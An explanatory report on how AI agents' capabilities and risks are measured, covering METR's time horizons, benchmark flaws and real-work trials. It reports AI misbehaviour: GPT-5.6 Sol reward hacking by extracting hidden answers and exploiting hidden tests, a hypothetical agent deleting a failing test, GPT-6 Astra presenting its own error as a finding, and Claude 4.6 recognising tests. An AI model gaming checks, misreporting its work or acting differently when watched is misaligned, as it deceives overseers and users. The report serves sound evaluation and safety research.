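# Measuring what autonomous AI agents can do and what risks they pose

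## What AI agents are and what evidence the International AI Safety Report found missing

An AI agent is a general-purpose AI model connected to tools, which plans and takes many steps toward a goal with little human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can search the web, run programs, edit files or hand parts of a job to other agents, and it continues until it finishes the job or something halts it. Anyone who plans to rely on an agent needs to know how much it can do and what it is likely to do wrong, but both have proved hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), a review of the science backed by 30 countries, described agents as an area of heavy investment and rapid progress, and listed kinds of evidence about AI capabilities and risks that were still missing.

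### How an agent carries out a task

Suppose a programmer gives an agent the goal of repairing an online shop that charges the wrong sales tax on some orders. The agent's core is a language model, a program trained to continue text, which on its own can only produce more text. Software called the scaffold gives the model tools and memory and runs it step after step. The scaffold sends the model the programmer's request and a list of available tools, such as those for searching the code, editing a file or running the shop's tests. The model writes a plan to find the tax calculation, reproduce the error, correct it and check the result. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to apply it to.

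The scaffold picks out that text, runs the search and adds the output to the model's next input. The model then writes another call, perhaps to open one of the files. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. If the tests still fail after an edit, the scaffold returns the failure message to the model, which may change its plan. The run ends when the model writes that the work is complete, or when the run reaches a limit the operator set on time, steps or money.

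Any test of an agent is therefore a test of the model and the scaffold together. Bengio and colleagues cite a review of 16 methods, including scaffolding, for improving a model after its main training. These methods generally used less than 1% of the computing power of that training, and they raised capabilities about as much as five times more training resources would have. A tester with a poor scaffold can therefore honestly report that a model lacks an ability that a later user with a better scaffold will find.

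Success on short tasks is also weak evidence of success on long ones, because each added step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power) and a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, which improves those odds, but Bengio and colleagues point to two studies of reasoning problems in which errors rose faster with the number of steps than a constant error rate per step would predict.

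A benchmark, the usual tool for comparing agents, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark built on the tax example would give every agent the same broken shop and count a success whenever a set of automatic checks passes at the end. It would measure an agent's capability (what it can do when it tries), not its propensity (what it tends to do when left to act). An agent capable of correcting the tax calculation is probably also capable of deleting the test that exposes the error, so that everything appears to work. Its propensity to do so is how often it deletes the test unprompted.

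Testers measure capability and propensity differently. To measure capability, they try to get the best performance they can, using good tools and several attempts. To measure propensity, they need ordinary conditions and many runs, because a test of fifty runs will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand. They also cannot assume that an agent will behave as its underlying model does in a chat window. Casper and Mindermann (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same models do as chatbots.

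### What the January 2025 edition found

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where attending countries agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. An interim version followed in May 2024, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired a group of 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The British government provided operational support but left the content to the experts, who wrote for policymakers and deliberately recommended no policies.

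By the time of the International AI Safety Report, developers had built agents for web browsing, online shopping, software development, scientific research and cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues found that, on most such work, agents succeeded at tasks of low to medium complexity and failed at those that needed many steps. Their most concrete evidence came from an evaluation on 77 tasks, which ranged from exploiting simple website flaws to training machine learning models. The best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed nearly 40% of the tasks when testers gave them a scaffold. People who had 30 minutes for each task did about as well, though they would presumably have solved more with a whole day. On seven difficult tasks modelled on AI research itself, o1 made partial progress on two and solved none.

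Progress was nevertheless quick. On a quality-checked part of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software engineering problems, the top score rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024. But most experts agreed that AI could not independently carry out long projects, such as several days of programming or research.

Parts of the report were out of date before it was published. The experts considered evidence published before 5 December 2024, and in the weeks that followed OpenAI shared early results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had done far better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests, including one of abstract reasoning that he and many others had thought was out of reach. He also wrote that there was no public information about what o3 could do in the real world, particularly on open-ended tasks.

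The experts tied several risks to autonomy. Users might not know what their agents were doing, attackers might hijack an agent, and agents dealing with other agents might create complex new hazards. Job losses could be especially severe if agents learned to complete longer sequences of tasks unsupervised. The most extreme risk was loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The experts agreed that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, but they disagreed widely about the years ahead. They divided the problem into capability (whether future systems will be able to undermine human control) and propensity (whether any of them will use that ability).

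Bengio and colleagues listed these gaps in the evidence:

- There was no comprehensive, up-to-date index of what AI systems could do, only a patchwork of academic and company publications that new models soon made obsolete.
- Evaluation results often failed to replicate when researchers reran the experiments or tried different data.
- There was no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what a person can already do with existing technology.
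- On loss of control, researchers needed more observations of misbehaviour in existing systems, and an analysis of which capabilities would actually be dangerous. For many of those capabilities no widely accepted benchmark existed.

Evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable, they added, because commercial incentives may bias what companies collect about their own products.

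These gaps contribute to what the report calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early, on limited evidence, may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a risk may arrive before anyone has prepared for it. As an example of how quickly a risk can grow, the report cites students cheating with general-purpose AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Companies and governments have tried to ease the dilemma with early warning systems. Some require safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to show evidence of safety before releasing a model. Both kinds depend on accurate tests. For example, if a test misses a danger, the safeguards its score should have triggered will not take effect.

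### The evaluation gap

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article in Transformer by the report's writers, argued in the autumn of 2025 that one edition a year was too slow. It said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, had been a recent development in January, but that nine months later millions of people used them daily. A shorter Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) appeared on 15 October. In its foreword, Bengio wrote that new training techniques had enabled AI systems to reason step by step and operate autonomously for longer, and that these advances also made the systems harder to oversee.

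The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, followed in February. It described agents as "increasingly capable and reliable" but still prone to basic errors that limited their usefulness in many settings. It said agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That figure is now well out of date, since by December 2026 agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Researchers measure a task's length by how long it would take a person, and they call the length an agent can handle at a given success rate its time horizon.

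The 2026 edition also uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of test results to predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. A year earlier, Bengio and colleagues had already described existing risk assessment as mostly "spot checks", in which testers observe a system in a set of specific situations, and had warned that these checks often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Test scores can also be too high or too low. Some models had trained on the answers to the benchmarks later used to grade them, which inflates their scores, while a weak scaffold or poorly written instructions can make a model seem less capable than it is.

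A newer source of error is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and to behave differently as a result. Casper and Mindermann describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The model remarked so often that it was probably in a test that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. Evaluation awareness most affects tests of propensity, or how a model tends to behave. A model that solves a difficult problem in a test has shown that it can solve it, even if it recognised the test, but a model that behaves well under observation may still behave badly elsewhere.

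### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

In May 2026, researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting agenda, published in July with more than 100 contributors, sets out what scientists should try to learn next. It complements the International AI Safety Report, which reviews what they already know.

Casper and Mindermann found that agents are consistently less reliable in practice than benchmark results suggest, and they ask for benchmarks that close this gap. They want evaluators to document the system's version, its environment, the exact task, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the criterion for success, since a different configuration may give a different result. They also call for better ways to detect rare or suppressed capabilities, and for tests that models cannot tell apart from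 real use. Part of their case for this work is that risk evaluations tend to underestimate danger, because the worst behaviour testers observe is only a lower bound on the worst that can happen. In their judgement, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

The agenda also covers confining agents to closed environments, defending them against instructions that attackers hide in material the agents read, and monitoring them while they run. A companion report organises these safeguards under ten principles, each matched to a hazard.

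| Principle | Hazard it addresses |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent acquires or uses more access than its task needs |
| Traceable identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or on whose authority |
| Auditability | No record exists from which to investigate what an agent did |
| Validated deployment | An organisation puts an agent to use without knowing how it fails |
| Adversarial resilience | Attackers exploit an agent, its software supply chain or its links to other agents |
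| Multi-agent stability | Errors spread and grow as agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | An agent drifts outside its authorised limits during a run and nobody notices |
| Interruptibility | Nobody can stop, pause or reverse a harmful action |
| Legibility | People cannot follow how an agent reached a decision |
| Human oversight | An agent takes a high-stakes or irreversible step without human review |

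Validated deployment depends most directly on measurement before release. The contributors caution that testing before deployment is not enough to predict how an agent will behave once it is running. These principles record emerging practice and expert agreement, and the contributors call the findings exploratory. They also doubt that the main problem is a lack of better science. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers had too little incentive to apply them.

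Even so, companies need some idea of what an agent can do and how it behaves before they can set sensible limits on it, and governments need the same knowledge to set sensible limits on the companies. Researchers have estimated how long a task an agent can complete, checked whether it does as well on the work people want done as its test scores suggest, and measured how often it misbehaves and how much harm results.

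## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, produces the best-known estimates of what agents can do on their own. A benchmark score of 60% gives little idea of how much of a person's work an agent could take over. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

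### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first chooses tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success that a program can check. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. A review of the paper, later titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mentions one task of about eight hours, which is to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor.

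METR then hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary average. For example, if one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8) and the ordinary average is five. About four people attempt a typical task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

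METR next builds the agent by connecting the model to a scaffold, which it chooses and adjusts on a small separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, though a March 2026 METR research note by Alexander Barry gives eight runs as typical. Each run either passes or fails. Software and human reviewers also check the runs for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. METR normally counts such runs as failures.

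Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. For each agent, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because some tasks are closely related, METR gives less weight to each task from a large family.

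The horizon for any other success rate p follows by rearranging:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Since 2 hours is one eighth of 16, (1/4)^(1/β) = 1/8, so β = 2/3. For a 4-hour task, t/h is 1/4, and (1/4)^(2/3) is about 0.40, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.40, or about 72%. For a 64-hour task, the predicted chance is about 28%.

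At a 99% success rate, the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by (1/99)^1.5, which is just under one minute. The same curve could therefore give an agent a horizon of two working days or about one minute, depending on how often its user can tolerate failure.

METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly failed one run in a hundred, even a perfect agent would barely reach 99%. The one-minute figure in the example is extrapolated from the curve, which Barry found fits poorly at this end because models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them.

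A horizon of 16 hours describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, not how long the agent runs unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could run for weeks on easy work without having a long horizon. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

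A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent may therefore be far more or far less reliable at one particular kind of job than a user would expect from its horizon.

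### How fast horizons have grown

The 2025 paper used 170 tasks and covered models going back to 2019. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The new suite narrowed the error margins for strong models, but the margins were still wide.

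| Model | 50% time horizon, version 1.1 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

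These are the January values. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The new tasks also changed the measured speed of progress. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% from the old suite to the new one, and the first GPT-4's fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. With old models lower and new ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which is growth of about 7-fold a year. The starting year matters even more. Counting from 2024, the doubling time in version 1.1 was 89 days, or about 17-fold a year.

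By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the strongest systems solve most of its tasks, so its scores no longer distinguish between them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra also pointed to agents that had written a web browser or a compiler, which are well-specified projects that would take one person weeks or months. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure such agents properly.

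Saturation makes a horizon uncertain because it leaves few failures from which to estimate where the curve falls. If an agent solves nearly every task, many different curves fit its results about equally well, and they cross the 50% line at very different task lengths. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

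On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about 10-fold growth a year. After version 1.1 came out, a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error made up a sizeable share of computing spending. By November, growth had not slowed to the earlier rate of doubling every seven months.

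METR mostly had to estimate how long the longer tasks take people. This was already true of long tasks in version 1.1, where METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Paying several professionals to spend a week each on one task is expensive, and some of them will fail, so their attempts won't provide a usable completion time.

### Counting runs in which the agent cheated

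The largest disagreement over a single model's horizon came from the scoring. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

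| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affected the curve's position.

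Each of these treatments has a flaw. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the agent could not have solved the task honestly, which is unknown because it did not try. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with a skill it did not use. Leaving the run out is neutral only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it could not. Here the horizon, which is meant to measure capability, depended heavily on the agent's propensity to cheat. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

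METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not significantly beyond the best models of its time. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Errors in the human times

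The curve treats each task's length as known, but people vary a great deal in how long they take. Using tasks that several people had completed, Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks with only an expert's estimate, the factor is four. The longest tasks probably appear longest partly because their listed times are too high, as with extreme values in any noisy data, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry's rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% reduction.

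*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November, found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is for a typical professional, because someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six. Accounting for the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also found that if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3.

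The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because it depends on the ratio between horizons. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. That could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to its best people, which would make the long tasks look too short. True growth would then be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and asked METR for more.

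### Errors from the curve and the choice of tasks

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each exam question and the ability of each student from the students' answers. They treated the models as students and the tasks as questions, then compared each task's difficulty for the models with the time it takes a person.

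Over most of the range, tasks got steadily harder for AI as they got longer, but a 30-minute task was barely harder than a 2-minute one. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed the curve to bend, it predicted results on new tasks better than a version of METR's formula did, on all 12 measures they tried. The two curves differ most for GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and nearly coincide for the strongest models.

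Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they are concerned that nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest they studied. If difficulty levels off again between, say, two days and two weeks, a small improvement in a model would look like a huge leap in its horizon. The November update moved into this range.

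Other choices of curve have mattered more for recent models. Barry changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them it dropped more steeply. Across a range of reasonable curves, Barry found 50% horizons for recent models up to 35% lower than METR's and 80% horizons up to twice as high.

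The ranking of models seems less sensitive to the choice of formula. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and also tried a formula in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats such horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, not as constants of a model.

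Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. It often accounts for a factor of two in either direction, and a handful of tasks can determine the result. METR has published some of its tasks and kept the rest private. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone, compared with 12 hours on all the tasks. A model could have trained on the answers to public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that this had not happened. Most of the difference came from a few public tasks about optimising machine learning code, which the model is especially good at.

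### Task unrealism

Better statistics cannot settle whether the tasks resemble the work people want done. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes the common reading of METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. The objection, known as task unrealism, is that a suite of tidy, automatically scored problems leaves out much of what makes real jobs difficult.

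METR accepts much of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, most of which involves other people and has no automatic test of success. The 2025 paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that agents' scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result. The human times also come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

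METR responds that the growth is real even if the level does not carry over to other fields. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, with horizons that were much longer or much shorter. But the method works badly in some fields, since a time horizon means little if tasks that take humans longer are no harder for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time humans needed poorly predicted AI success on METR's video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of paid work.

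Evidence from outside the original suite suggests that the gap is large. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and models remained weaker at these than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart implies.

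## Checking test scores against real work

Time horizons, like most published scores for agents, come from tasks that a program can grade. In most jobs, a client or a colleague decides whether the work is good enough, and weeks may pass before anyone notices a mistake. This difference is one cause of the evaluation gap between test results and real use. To measure the gap, researchers have graded agents by hand on their own work, recorded what happens to tasks that employees delegate, and timed people working with and without AI.

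### The main kinds of agent benchmark

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair code. Each task consists of a real bug report or feature request from a public Python project and the project's code from before a programmer resolved the request. The agent edits the code, and a scoring program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests failed before the programmer's fix and should now pass, while others already passed and should still pass if the agent has broken nothing.

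OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a computer. The agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard in ordinary programs, such as a browser or a spreadsheet. When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks the files and settings it left behind.

In tau-bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, who may want something the company's rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The scoring program compares the final state of the company's database with the state that correct handling would produce. Tau-bench also reports the chance that an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task, because a company has to treat all its customers properly. An agent that handles a request correctly 80% of the time will do so eight times in a row only about 17% of the time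 (0.8 to the eighth power).

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, but that figure is too old to describe current agents.

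Developers now mostly report scores on harder successors to these benchmarks. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of scores but none for SWE-bench, tau-bench or the Remote Labor Index. The table combines some figures from that announcement with two coding results, one from Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* and one from Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026).

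| Benchmark | Work | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder code repairs | Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% |
| Real-SWE | Changes to companies' private code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs done by typing commands | GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |

The OSWorld figure includes credit for partly finished tasks, so GPT-6 Astra did not necessarily complete 72.6% of them. The newer Claude model scored less than half as much on Real-SWE, which uses private code, as its predecessor did on SWE-Bench Pro. Real-SWE's tasks involve billing, taxes and moving customers between systems, and an agent has to learn each company's conventions. The code was not on the public internet, so no model could have been trained on a public copy. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and a different ten could easily give a different score.

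### Faults in the scoring

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) examined ten agent benchmarks and found faults that could raise or lower scores. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, outscoring an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the correct response leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing. In SWE-Lancer, agents could access the test files and score 100% without solving any task. Some of OSWorld's checks relied on websites that had since changed, so they failed agents that had done the task correctly.

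In other cases the agent solves the problem, but its solution is not ready to use. *METR Research Update*, a 2025 study, covered 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers read the code and found none of it ready to use. The code lacked adequate tests of its own, broke the projects' formatting rules or was poorly written.

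METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026. It asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 solutions that agents had written for SWE-bench tasks. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some good human work. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their code after a review. Better instructions may prevent some of the problems that lead maintainers to reject code. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark called FrontierCode, it told the model to follow each project's conventions, avoid unnecessary test files and write code fit to merge. The model scored 53.3% on the main set of tasks.

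### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tried to automate the jobs of its own staff. It selected tasks they do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and running small experiments, and wrote a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. People then graded the models' work against the list. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

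*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the first round, published in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, which Epoch still counts as failure because a manager would have sent back every piece of their work. The requirements the models missed also tended to be the difficult ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled an employee who read only the conclusion.

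*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the November round, covered six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful with evaluations that use one model to grade another.

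Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed any of them. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task before the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, only tasks that models fail will remain. The tasks also come from one small organisation with its own standards.

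### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has much more data, because its researchers use coding agents all day. In November 2026 it published new figures in *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

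In September, OpenAI explained how it judges success in an earlier *Research acceleration* post (2026). An AI classifier decided whether the agent had succeeded, using only tasks with evidence of the outcome. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed.

This method probably overstates how well agents would do on research as a whole. Work with an uncertain outcome is likely to be open-ended, and agents do open-ended work badly. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and presumably keep much of the work they expect an agent to get wrong. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

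Other features of the data hide the agents' abilities. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, so the success rate can stay flat. Some delegated tasks are also impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong.

In the September post, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning an agent that can complete clearly specified research jobs under human direction. Some of these jobs would take an experienced person several days. In the preceding six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

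### METR's tests of judgement

Most benchmarks of AI research ask an agent to make a training program run faster or learn more, which a computer can measure. METR (2026) pointed out in July that these problems often differ from the work at leading companies, where people have already heavily optimised the code. An agent might do well on a textbook problem and still be unable to improve a company's code. Most of the benchmarks also either report no human score for comparison or report only what people achieved in 8 or 40 hours.

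Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement for the November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America, which was relaying an account in MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026).

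These tasks come closer to testing whether a model can decide what research is worth doing, a skill that is hard to teach by trial and error because the outcome may take months to appear. But the scores are harder to interpret. Researchers reject many of their colleagues' proposals too, so the failure of every AI design is stronger evidence against the models if the same reviewers would have accepted a fair number of human designs. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised agent benchmarks, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

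### Whether people work faster with AI

An agent that cannot finish a job alone may still save its user time. Researchers call this benefit uplift, and the most reliable way to measure it is a controlled trial. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

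The 19% figure applies to tools that are long out of date, but the trial is still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. This is a problem for the many surveys that ask employees to estimate their own time savings.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the true speedup was probably larger and that the method had become unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most, because they did not want to work without AI. Many also ran several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done.

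In a November 2026 pilot study, METR found that people were 1.8 times faster with the newer model it tested. That is a large change from early 2025, though a pilot is mainly meant to try out a method.

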